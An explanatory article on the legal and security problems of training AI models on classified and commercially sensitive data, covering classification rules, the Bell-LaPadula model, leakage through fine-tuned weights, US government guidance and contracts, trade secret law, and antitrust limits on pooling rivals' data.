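# Training AI on classified and commercially sensitive data: classification, aggregation and sharing across security domains

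## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Training AI on restricted data means adjusting a model using files that only some people may read. The files may contain classified information, which a government protects at a set level under a law or executive order, or commercially sensitive data, whose disclosure would harm a business or distort competition. Agencies and companies want such models because general-purpose models have not been trained on their internal files. The problem is that the trained model can reveal what it learned from the files to people who are not allowed to read them.

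Suppose an intelligence agency fine-tunes a language model on its own reporting, meaning that it continues training an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of text. Some of the reports identify a human source in Asia. An officer on the Iraq desk, who holds a Top Secret clearance, asks the model who supplies the agency's information on Chinese weapons, and the model returns a real name. The name has now reached someone with no need to know it, even though nobody broke in and it never left the building. The case adapts one that Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, described to Erik German (2026) for *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond said. He now runs a company that sells an alternative to training on secrets, so he has an interest in the warning, but US regulations also give such names special protection. Under the rules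 in the eCFR's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), an official may classify a human source's identity for up to 75 years, where the ordinary limit is 25.

The same problem arises with commercially sensitive data. A carmaker might buy brakes from two competing suppliers, each of which has shared its designs in confidence. The carmaker fine-tunes a design assistant on both sets of files and lets both suppliers use it. When an engineer at one firm asks how to stop a part from overheating, the assistant proposes the cooling channel that the other firm invented. It can do this without copying any of the rival's drawings. The same thing can happen inside one company. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes an employee, Bob, who may not open the personnel department's files but may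 use a model that the company fine-tuned on them. According to the paper, such a model "effectively flattens internal data silos".

### The vocabulary of restriction

Classification levels rank information by how much harm its disclosure would do. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still governs US classification, officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

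A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level, but it does not by itself give access to any of that information. The order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, which is a determination that the person needs specific information to carry out an authorised government function. The officer on the Iraq desk has the clearance and the signed agreement but not the need-to-know.

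Caveats are markings that narrow the readership further. NOFORN bars foreign nationals. An agency that receives classified information may normally pass it to another agency without asking, but under ORCON (originator control) it must first get the consent of the agency that produced it. A compartment is a category of classified material open only to people admitted to it by name, whatever their clearance. One form is the special access program. Only a few senior officials may create one, and only where a statute requires it or where the threat is exceptional and the normal eligibility rules are too weak.

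Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information below the classified levels that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Every federal agency must run a CUI programme, a requirement the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) restated in a September 2026 notice. Commercially sensitive data has no official levels. It is protected by trade secret law, contracts and regulation, and the protection depends heavily on what the owner agreed to when handing the data over.

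A label here means all the restrictions on an item: its level, compartments, caveats and any conditions its owner has set. Britain's scheme, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy*, has near equivalents for most of these terms, though few match exactly.

| US term | Nearest British term | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | OFFICIAL, SECRET, TOP SECRET | OFFICIAL takes in most public-sector information and needs no national security vetting; there is no Confidential tier |
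| NOFORN | National caveats such as UK EYES ONLY | They apply only at SECRET and TOP SECRET, and can admit named allies |
| ORCON | A handling instruction that confines material to named organisations | Users ask the information's creator before sharing more widely |
| Compartment | Codeword | A single word in capitals that gives cover to one asset or event; a loose match |
| Need-to-know | Need-to-know | The policy sets it beside a "need-to-share" |
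| CUI | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | The test is likely damage and outside interest, not a list of laws |
| Commercially sensitive data | A descriptor for commercially damaging or confidential information | It can accompany any of the three tiers |

### Training on data and reading it

A language model consists of weights, the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. A document can be used with a model in three ways, only two of which change its weights.

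In pretraining, a developer builds the model from a vast body of general text. In fine-tuning, someone continues the process on a narrower set, such as a company's reports or an agency's cables. The mechanics are much the same in both. The training software shows the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If *w* stands for the weights, *d* for the text, *L* for the error and η for a small step size, one step in its simplest form is:

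*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∇*L*(*w*(old), *d*)

After the software has used a document to update the model's weights, it can discard the document. The new weights still depend on it, and every later answer depends on those weights, no matter who asks. Testing is needed to find out how much of any one document can be recovered from them.

The third way is for the model to read data at the time of use. A user pastes a document into the prompt, or a retrieval system finds relevant files and adds their text to the question. The answer then depends on both the weights and the document, but the weights don't change. Once the session closes and the system clears the text, the next user gets the same model as before. A retrieval system can also check permissions for each file before any text reaches the model. In German's account of such systems, the Iraq analyst's library contains no classified documents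 on China, and the model never trained on any, so its answer to the question about sources in Asia can't draw on them.

When a model only reads text in a prompt, the provider may still keep that text in a cache or later use it as training data, which would bring it into the weights. A separate March notice from ISOO (2026) draws a similar distinction for federal agencies. It describes "open" AI systems, which may adjust themselves in response to what users enter, and "closed" ones, which change only when their developers or administrators change them. It also describes an intermediate, one-way type that takes in outside information but does not use or spread a user's input beyond the session or a boundary set by the administrator.

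Letting a model read sensitive data is much easier to control than training on it, but Bhatt and colleagues give two reasons to train. They argue that fine-tuning embeds the knowledge of a field more effectively than retrieval does, and that it cuts running costs because each question needs less accompanying text. They regard retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning, not a replacement. Governments are also interested in training. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that models on the Pentagon's classified networks could until then read secret data but not learn from it, and that the department was preparing to let companies train models on it.

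### Two rules from 1973

Computer security has a standard account of how to keep people with different clearances apart on one machine. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the MITRE Corporation, described a computer as a set of subjects, which are programs running on behalf of users, and a set of objects, such as files. Every subject and object has a level and a set of need-to-know categories. A subject *S* may have access to an object *O* only if two conditions hold:

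level(*S*) ≥ level(*O*), and categories(*S*) ⊇ categories(*O*)

The second condition means the subject must hold every category attached to the object. People usually shorten the whole rule to "no reading up".

That rule alone leaves a gap, which the 1973 report shows with an example. If a program appends Secret material to a Confidential file, a user with a Confidential clearance can read that material without opening anything marked above Confidential. The report concludes that the system must prevent the append. Later volumes made this a separate rule, "no writing down", under which a program that can read material at one level may not write to an object at a lower one.

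Bell and LaPadula also proved, by induction on the system's steps, that a system which starts in a secure state stays secure if labels never change and every new grant of access meets the reading condition. They wanted "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy", meaning a guarantee. Engineers still build on the model. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing the gateway between an AI assistant and its surroundings, uses it as the main axis of control, on the grounds that disclosure is the chief risk and that sectors such as health care and finance already sort their data into tiers. But the labels in that framework attach to text passing in and out of the assistant, and text behaves much like a file.

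### Why a set of weights fits the rules badly

A file has one label, and its holder can share or withhold it. If a folder contains a page that a reader may not see, a clerk can remove that page. A document used in training cannot be removed from a model's weights in the same way, because training spreads its effect across many weights, and each weight is also affected by many other documents.

In Bell and LaPadula's terms, a training run is a program that reads every file in the collection and writes to a single object. The writing rule then requires the weights to be classified at least as high as the most sensitive file and to carry every category found in any of the files (combining real labels, including their caveats, is harder). The reading rule admits only people who hold all those categories. If an agency trained a model on reports from forty compartments, only the few officials admitted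 to all forty could use it. Bhatt and colleagues reach the same conclusion for commercial data. They hold that a user may have access to a fine-tuned model only if that user may open every document in the fine-tuning set, and they concede that a model trained on all of a company's private data might have no authorised users. The old rules therefore apply to weights, but following them faithfully tends to defeat the purpose of building the model.

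Updating an AI model makes the problem worse, because further training on more sensitive files raises the classification of an object that people are already using. The 1973 proof covers fixed labels, and an extended version covers clearances that rise and classifications that fall. Bell and LaPadula had not yet documented the case where a classification rises, and they expected it to raise "severe questions" about whether the system would remain usable.

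The Obama administration's order also creates a legal complication, because it defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". On a plain reading, the officer on the Iraq desk has access to the source's name from the day the agency lets her use the model if some question would make the model reveal it, even if she never asks that question.

Restricted data is hard to protect by controlling a model's answers while leaving its weights alone. A filter can catch a pattern such as an account number, but it cannot detect whether a sentence derives from a file that Bob may not open. Reviewers cannot classify the answers in advance either. A blog post from Canisius University points out that a model has no finite list of answers to check, unlike older inference software, whose rules people wrote and could read. Developers could instead train the model to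 refuse according to the user's role. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), which tests that idea, cautions that models may seem to respect access boundaries and then fail on real data or detailed policies.

All of these measures make a leak less likely, but none rules one out, and the main dispute is over how much that matters. Bhatt and colleagues hold that only deterministic control is acceptable, and Microsoft sells a product built on that principle. Governments, however, do not demand certainty for all data. The Cabinet Office describes protection at OFFICIAL as "proportionate rather than guaranteed", but tolerates very little risk at TOP SECRET. A filter that is good enough for a council's planning files may therefore be inadequate for the names of agents, so any judgement about a model has to start from the data it was trained on.

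### The order of the work

For that reason, the builder must first establish, source by source, whether the agency or company that controls the material allows training on it, since no later safeguard can make up for missing consent. The builder then checks whether files that are harmless individually could reveal a secret together, which US rules call classification by compilation. Once a model exists, the builder tests it for leakage, especially memorisation, the storing of training text in the weights in a form the model can reproduce. The test results inform which label the model should carry. That label governs how the model may move between security domains, which are networks run under one policy and approved for data up to a given label. It also governs which users the model may serve and with what limits. If a restricted file turns up in a training set that was not approved to hold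 it, which security staff call a spill, deleting the file does not remove its effect on the weights. The builder must then return to the question of permission for a model that has already been trained.

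## Checking what the rules on classified sources allow

The main US rules on classified information are older than language models. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a blog post of August 2026, still names Executive Order 13526 of 2009 as their source. The order has no provision on training, so a builder must work out how rules written for human readers apply to a training run. For each file, the builder checks five things: who originated it, its classification level, its caveats, the purpose for which the agency may use it, and the system on which it may be held. The builder leaves out the file if any of these rules out training.

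Suppose the intelligence agency that wants to fine-tune a model on its reporting also holds cables from other agencies, a British assessment and a paper from a nuclear weapons laboratory.

### Who originated the data

The origin of a cable often matters little to an officer reading it, because agencies may normally pass classified information to one another without asking the originator. It matters more in training, because if another agency later corrects or withdraws its cable, the recipient can delete the file but not its effect on the model's weights. The builder should therefore start by listing the originators, and leave out files whose originator nobody can identify.

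The applicable law also depends on where a document came from. The laboratory's paper probably contains Restricted Data, a category that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created for nuclear secrets. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, except data the government has since removed from the category. The 2009 order does not override the Act. An agency that merely holds the paper cannot declassify it. The Department of Energy has that power, and shares it with the Pentagon for data mainly about the military use of atomic weapons.

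Restricted Data raises a further difficulty for AI because, on the usual reading of the Act, nuclear weapons data is secret from the moment anyone produces it, a doctrine known as "born secret". Ordinary classification starts with an official's decision about particular information. A model that worked out a weapon design from unclassified physics could therefore produce Restricted Data that none of its training files contained. The doctrine's reach is unsettled. The government tried to enforce it against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, but dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

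ISOO has separate notices on mixing atomic energy information (2011) and NATO information (2012) with ordinary classified information, and another on protecting information Britain shares (2014). In a document, an author can keep such material in separately marked paragraphs. Material can't be separated and marked this way in a model's weights, so the safest course is to leave Restricted Data, a category of atomic energy information, out of training unless everyone who will use the model is entitled to it.

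Allied rules give the originator similar power. Britain does so through its handling instructions. Under Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework, only the originator may change a classification, and the AUSTEO caveat (Australian eyes only) limits access to Australian citizens. An engineer at an American company could not work on a training set that contained AUSTEO files, whatever their clearance. NATO requires consent from the originator, which may be a member state or a NATO body, before anyone lowers a document's classification or releases it outside the alliance. For the British assessment in the example, the agency would have to ask the British government. An agreement to let American analysts read the assessment would not settle whether the agency may train a model on it.

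### At what level

Classified US documents carry a
separate classification marking on each portion. A reader cleared only for Confidential can therefore receive the Confidential paragraphs of a Secret report. A model builder can select training paragraphs in the same way, although paragraphs that are harmless individually may be classified as a compilation. *ICD 710*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes standardised markings as the intelligence community's primary means of protecting its sources and methods. These markings are lost in training and the model can't reliably reproduce them, so an officer who receives its answer can't tell whether a sentence comes from an unclassified paragraph or a Secret one.

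The builder also depends on correct markings, and many are wrong. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, described an August request to industry in which officials blamed old software and manual work for high error rates and frequent over-classification. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million pages of paper. Over-classification needlessly shrinks the training set, but under-classification is worse because a file marked too low passes the check. Security staff can later correct the marking and lock the file away, but a model may already have trained on it.

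The Pentagon wants AI to help mark classified information. In October 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered a small-scale deployment, within six months, of an Air Force system called ACME, which may eventually become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Federal News Network covered the system in late November in *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Better markings would make training sets safer, but Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that AI might also misclassify information faster than people do. A builder who relies on automated markings should have people check a sample, focusing on files close to the limit of what the training site may hold.

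### Under which caveats

ORCON, the caveat that gives the originating agency control over further spread, is the hardest to apply to training. The governing rule, ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, aims to let the originator keep "knowledge, supervision, and control" of where the material goes. It covers both the "dissemination" and the "extraction" of information, but neither term clearly includes or excludes training.

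There is a reasonable argument that it doesn't if everyone who uses the model already holds the report, since weights are not a copy of the report and nobody new learns anything from it. The argument fails once the model has a wider audience, because agencies build such models to give people access to what the reports contain, and the 2009 order defines access as an ability or opportunity to gain knowledge. The word "extraction" also weakens the argument, since fine-tuning draws information out of a document for use somewhere else.

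The question is easier to answer if the builder separates loading the files, training on them and letting people use the model. Loading appears to need permission. A technical specification from ODNI's Chief Information Officer requires that "persons or NPEs" be granted the ability to access or distribute ORCON data before they do so. An NPE is a non-person entity, such as a program or device, and training software seems to be one. If so, the agency needs permission even if no person opens the file. The training run then extracts information, and opening the model to users disseminates whatever they can get out of it.

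A cautious builder would ask for consent to all of this in one written request that names the model, the training site, any company staff who can see the data, and the intended users. Every agency whose ORCON material is in the set must agree, and all of them must agree again before the builder opens the model to another agency. This is a heavier decision than an ordinary ORCON request, in which an agency can let one officer read a cable and refuse the next, because an agency that consents to training gives up control over which questions people will ask of its material. If an originator refuses, the builder cannot train on the cable, though the originator might still allow named readers to retrieve it.

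Builders may overlook that NOFORN bars foreign nationals from handling the data during training, as well as from the finished model if the model can reveal the material. A company may therefore have to replace some members of its usual engineering team. Compartments are stricter, since each person who handles the files must be admitted by name.

CUI has its own caveats, called limited dissemination controls. Some allow access by federal employees and contractors, and others exclude contractors, which would prevent an AI company from handling the files. DCSA, the Pentagon's agency for personnel and industrial security, says in its training material that anyone with an authorised lawful government purpose may have access to a document with no such control, but that this does not permit public release. CUI without a control is therefore the easiest restricted material to train on, provided the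 model remains in government use and its users have such a purpose.

### For what purpose

Someone building an AI system has to justify using a classified report to answer questions that nobody has asked yet, whereas an officer usually opens the report for a specific purpose, such as writing about Iraqi air defences. For US intelligence agencies, this is a legal issue as well as a need-to-know one, because Executive Order 12333 lets them collect, keep and share information about "US persons" (broadly, citizens, permanent residents and most American companies) only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved.

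Government lawyers applied those procedures to AI in guidance that ODNI released in November 2024, publicly archived as AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024). An agency that acquires a commercial model does not generally "collect" the personal data on which the company trained it. But an agency that fine-tunes a model on its own collected information must have an authorised purpose, determine in advance that the use complies with its procedures, and follow the rules on use, querying, retention and dissemination where they apply. It should coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI before training on information from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

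The lawyers also applied the querying rules for data obtained under Executive Order 12333 to people's prompts when a model is trained on that data. An analyst who asks the model about an American citizen may therefore need the same justification as for searching the original database. The guidance does not authorize sharing such a model with another agency, and any proposal to do so "will require separate consideration". No other public US rule comes as close to treating the sharing of a trained model as sharing its training data, although this guidance concerns Americans' privacy and not classification.

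Feldman argues in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), a comment in a national security law journal, that the old procedures fit models poorly. The Pentagon's version generally limits retention of unevaluated information about US persons to five years. If one training document passes its limit, the agency may have to discard or fully retrain the model. The dissemination rules would require each user to be eligible to see the whole training set, even if the model never revealed any of it. Feldman concludes that cautious lawyers will read the guidance as forbidding in-house training and will steer agencies towards commercial models that the agencies cannot inspect.

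Feldman proposes a safe harbour for models that do not memorise, pass adversarial tests and filter personal information from their answers. The law would then apply to "what the user sees", not to what shaped the weights. This would remove much of the absurdity, but it would also make legal protection depend on the quality of leakage tests. Testers who fail to extract a name have shown only that their own methods did not find it. The guidance is also somewhat less rigid than Feldman's reading, because under the phrase "where applicable" lawyers could decide that a rule written for databases has nothing to apply to. Feldman considers that argument and thinks few agency lawyers would risk relying on it.

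It is also unclear whether the guidance is still in force. Its drafters planned a review every six months, but ODNI had published no revision when Feldman wrote. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". The 2024 guidance was written to accompany that memorandum, so the phrase may well cover it. But the Attorney General's procedures are based on Executive Order 12333, which NSPM-11 does not change. An agency that trained on Americans' data today would still have to follow those procedures, possibly without any public explanation of how they apply to a model.

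### On which approved system

In Notice 2026-01, of 30 March 2026, ISOO forbids agency staff to input classified information or CUI into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment not approved for the material. The word "input" covers uploading a training set as well as typing a question.

Read literally, the ban also covers systems connected to environments that do meet the standards for CUI, but ISOO must mean those that don't. The condition about outside infrastructure is a more serious problem, since private companies run many of the computers on which the government uses AI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that is "cloud-only" and relies on safety software that OpenAI itself runs. If such a cloud counts as outside the agency's control, the ban would cover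 systems that the government has approved. ISOO probably did not intend this, because the same sentence goes on to mention systems "otherwise connected" to unapproved environments, which suggests that approval is the real test. An agency that plans to train in a contractor's cloud should still get this settled in writing.

The notice's distinction between open, closed and one-way AI systems helps an agency judge what will happen to an officer's question, but it is much less useful for judging a model that has already trained on secrets. If an agency fine-tunes a model on Secret cables and then freezes it, the model is closed by ISOO's definition, yet it may reproduce a cable for anyone who asks. A one-way system that keeps learning from restricted reporting would protect the officer's question but expose the reporting to other users.

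ISOO advises agencies to involve their chief information and information security officers, CUI programme manager, classification staff and IT staff in the decision. That list is too short for a training run because it omits the agencies that originated the data and the lawyers who must approve the purpose. ISOO also does not say what label a trained model carries, and its list of notices, which runs to November 2026, includes no further notice on AI.

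Someone must also approve the computers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), a fact sheet on a second June memorandum, classes systems that process classified information as national security systems. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reported that the new policy re-established the committee that oversees these systems and made the director of the National Security Agency their national manager. Approval for one level of data does not extend to the next. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools after months of security testing, but only for unclassified work.

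Approval for a system to read files also covers less than approval to train on them. A system that only reads a file needs to protect the file, the question and the answer. A training run adds a prepared copy of the whole data set, copies of the model saved during training in case of a crash, logs that may contain parts of the data, and the final weights. The approving official should know where each of these will be stored and who can copy it.

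### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing a way for companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon would pair a copy of a company's model with the classified data in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first try the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Earlier training contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

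These arrangements deal well with the last of the five questions. The accredited site meets the requirement for an approved system, and training a copy keeps the secrets out of the company's public model. Ownership of the data helps much less, because even if the Pentagon owns its copy of a CIA report, the CIA is still the originator, and an ORCON marking would still require its consent. It is also unclear from the published accounts who would own the trained weights. The trials on commercial satellite images would show whether training makes a model more useful, but not whether need-to-know restrictions would hold, because those images are not divided into compartments.

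According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, did not expect the information to reach the public, since the models would be for military use only. He was concerned that the whole department might share one model, which could then give classified information to staff without the right clearance. A locked data centre protects against leaks to outsiders, but preventing leaks within the department requires control over what goes into each model and who may use it.

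Contracts that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show what companies may already receive from the Pentagon. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed one in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the contracts allow the companies to receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases" and briefings on missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. They also anticipate "iterative refinement" of the companies' models in areas that include intelligence analysis.

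A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers, and receiving one doesn't give a company permission to train on it. But a company that adjusts its model until the scores improve lets the benchmark influence the weights, even if it never trains on the questions. The contract language that The Intercept quotes neither allows nor forbids training on what the companies receive, and the government blacked out much of the rest, including its descriptions of items added later. The clauses OpenAI has published from its own classified agreement govern what the department may do with the models and don't mention training on the department's data.

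An amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units and help staff use the company's system. This is consistent with the plan's promise of rare access, because an engineer can help people use a model without opening its training files. Engineers who do open those files would come under the National Industrial Security Program, which protects classified information that the US and foreign governments release to contractors, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. They would also need to meet the caveats on the particular files. A clearance sufficient to install software on a Secret network would not give an engineer access to compartmented files in the training set.

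Reporting since March describes AI spreading rapidly on classified networks but mentions no training run on classified data. AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* reported that the Pentagon announced deals in May with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to use their technology on those networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved to other suppliers' models, and mentioned models tuned for government use on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work. A model can run on a classified network without being trained on classified data. Defense Llama, for example, a version of Meta's model that Feldman cites as already in use on classified networks, was fine-tuned on military doctrine, humanitarian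 law and intelligence guides. As far as the public record shows, the Pentagon had not carried out its plan as of early December 2026.

The 2024 guidance left the sharing of models trained on intelligence for separate consideration. In NSPM-11, the president then gave the intelligence and defence chiefs 120 days, until early October 2026, to start joint exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves" (separately secured networks). If the exchanges include models trained on intelligence, every originator whose files were used to train one will have an interest in who can access it. NSPM-11's public text includes no procedure for asking them.

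## Checking what the owners of commercial data allow

Commercial files are rarely marked as systematically as classified ones. A supplier's test report may be marked only "confidential", while the limits on its use are in a contract that the model's builder has never seen. The builder has to find the terms under which the owner supplied each set of files.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret has legal protection only while it stays secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if it has economic value because others do not generally know it, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. European Union law sets a similar test.

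A model that leaks a trade secret can destroy the owner's right in it, whereas a patent or copyright survives publication. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people under no duty of confidence loses the property right in it. Suppose a chemical company fine-tunes a help-desk model on its process manuals and opens the model to customers. If the model reveals a secret reaction temperature to a customer who never signed a confidentiality agreement, the company has arguably disclosed its own secret. If the company never tested the model for leakage, a court might also doubt that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret.

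Someone who trains a model on another firm's trade secret can break the law before anything leaks. The Act forbids unauthorised use as well as disclosure, if the person knew or should have known of a duty to keep the information secret or limit its use. Training appears to count as use because the builder gains commercial value from the information, but courts have not settled the point. EU law goes further and lets courts order the recall or destruction of "infringing goods", which include goods whose functioning benefits significantly from a misused secret. It is also unsettled whether a model's weights count as goods.

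It is less clear whether a rival who extracts a secret by questioning a model has done anything wrong. US law permits reverse engineering, and asking a product questions looks a little like taking apart a purchased machine. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that copying a database by sending a website millions of automated requests could be improper, even though anyone could see each answer. An owner might use that reasoning against systematic extraction from a model, but it would help much less against a customer who asked one ordinary question.

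### Agreements written before AI training

Most confidentiality agreements do not mention AI, but a builder usually cannot treat that as permission to train on the data, because these agreements typically allow use only for a stated purpose. If a supplier shared its designs "to evaluate a possible purchase", training a design assistant on them falls outside that purpose.

Other standard terms can cause problems even where the permitted purpose is broad. The agreement may limit access to the recipient's own staff, in which case sending the files to an AI company breaches it. It may cover notes and analyses derived from the information, a phrase that could well include a model's weights. It usually requires the recipient to return or destroy everything when the agreement ends, which is easy with files but hard with a trained model.

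Some agreements contain a residuals clause, which lets the recipient's employees keep using whatever they retain in unaided memory. Such a clause is a weak justification for training a model on the owner's data, even if the builder argues that the model's weights are a kind of memory. These clauses normally refer to people, and engineers who copy a file into a training run are not relying on what they remember.

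Many software subscriptions allow the vendor to use customers' data to "improve the service", and a vendor may claim that this includes training. The customer should agree with the vendor in writing what this phrase covers before uploading anything. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies that quietly changing their terms to permit AI training on data they already held could be unfair or deceptive. The warning mainly concerned consumers, so a business customer should rely on its contract.

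### What a government may do with contractors' data

Governments hold large amounts of companies' technical data because they buy and operate complicated equipment. In US defence contracts, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid for development. If the contractor paid for all of it, the government normally gets "limited rights" in the detailed technical data. It may use, modify and reproduce the data internally. Without the contractor's written permission, it generally may not release the data outside the government, use it for manufacturing, or let another party use it. There are narrow exceptions for cases such as emergency repairs.

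If both sides paid, the government usually gets "government purpose rights", under which it may share the data with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use. These normally become unlimited rights after five years. If the government paid for everything, it has unlimited rights from the start. Whoever paid, it also has unlimited rights in data necessary for "installation, operation, maintenance, or training purposes", except detailed manufacturing or process data. "Training" here means teaching people to use the equipment, so the word is a weak basis for training a model on the data, but unlimited rights are broad enough to allow that anyway.

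Limited rights plausibly allow officials to train a model on government computers for government staff, because the data never leaves the government. The defence rules also let certain support contractors see limited-rights data, but only firms whose main job is to give the government impartial advice on managing a programme. An AI company hired to supply a model probably doesn't qualify.

Officials may presume that they have unlimited rights in unmarked data, but a contractor has six months after delivery to ask to add a marking it omitted by mistake. An agency that trains a model on the data in the first month may later find that it has already shared a model containing restricted information. Waiting six months is a minor inconvenience by comparison.

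Under a separate criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, a federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets or confidential business figures without legal authority can face up to a year in prison and must lose their job. The Act punishes disclosure, so training a model for internal use probably does not breach it. Giving another contractor access to the model might breach it, since the Act covers making information known "in any manner or to any extent". An official seems unlikely to be prosecuted for a model's answer that nobody foresaw, but one who had seen the model fail a leakage test would be in a much worse position. Companies cannot sue for damages under the Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), though they can ask a court to block a planned disclosure.

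### Government data in vendors' hands

The same conflict arises in reverse when an agency uploads its own files to a vendor's model. The White House budget office, OMB, addressed this in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, agencies' contracts must forbid vendors from using non-public agency data, or the results the AI produces from it, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's express consent. The ban does not cover a private model that a vendor trains for the agency alone.

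The memorandum directs agencies and does not bind companies by itself. Federal acquisition rules would have to change to bind them, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so a vendor's duty depends on its contract. OMB also exempts AI in common commercial products such as word processors, if the products are widely available and have substantial uses besides AI, even though an assistant in office software may have access to more of an agency's files than any specialised system does.

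The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government buy through, spent much of 2026 writing a clause to put such protections into contracts. The law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in *AI for GSA Contractors* that the first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI that a contractor merely used while doing the work as well as AI it supplied. Baker Botts, another law firm, objected that the draft gave the government ownership of improvements and feedback tied to government data, regardless of who had paid for them. The firm warned that leading AI companies might stop selling through GSA.

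GSA published a narrower version in June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a ban on using government data for "training, fine-tuning or otherwise improving an LLM", including models run by third parties. The ban is broader than OMB's, which covers only publicly or commercially available AI. The June draft also required contractors to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, and to delete it and certify the deletion when the contract ended.

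The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that this makes it agency policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. The rulemaking was still to come in late November, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026). Will does not report that GSA dropped the training ban, but a contractor should check the wording in its own contract. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, and it expressly covers AI-enabled document tools, which narrows the gap that OMB's exemption leaves.

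The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes a new category of protected information, "government usage context". It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. For example, if a vendor's logs showed that an agency's questions about one foreign port had tripled in a week, someone could infer that something was planned there, even if the logs contained no agency documents. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, had proposed a very similar test in July.

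The June draft's rules on human access are poorly suited to training. They required "eyes off" handling, meaning automated controls that stop the vendor's staff from viewing government data. These controls protect a file during ordinary use, but a model trained on the file can still learn secrets that no engineer has read. If an agency asks a vendor to fine-tune a model for it, people also have to inspect the training files for errors and material included by mistake. The contract should name these inspectors and require that they work for the agency or have its approval.

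### Why pooling rivals' data can be unlawful without a leak

Competition law restricts what rivals may learn from one another, and it can apply even when every owner has agreed to share. Suppose competing landlords give their current rents to one software company, whose model uses them to recommend rents to each landlord. The recommendations can convey information about rivals' rents even if no landlord sees another's figures. A landlord who would have cut a rent to fill an empty flat may keep it unchanged because the recommendation reflects that nearby rivals aren't cutting theirs. Tenants then pay more, even if the model gets a perfect score on a leakage test.

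The US Justice Department made broadly this case in a 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under the settlement the department announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data when its software sets a price. It may train its models on non-public data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. Its models may not estimate the effect of location on rents for any area smaller than a state. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

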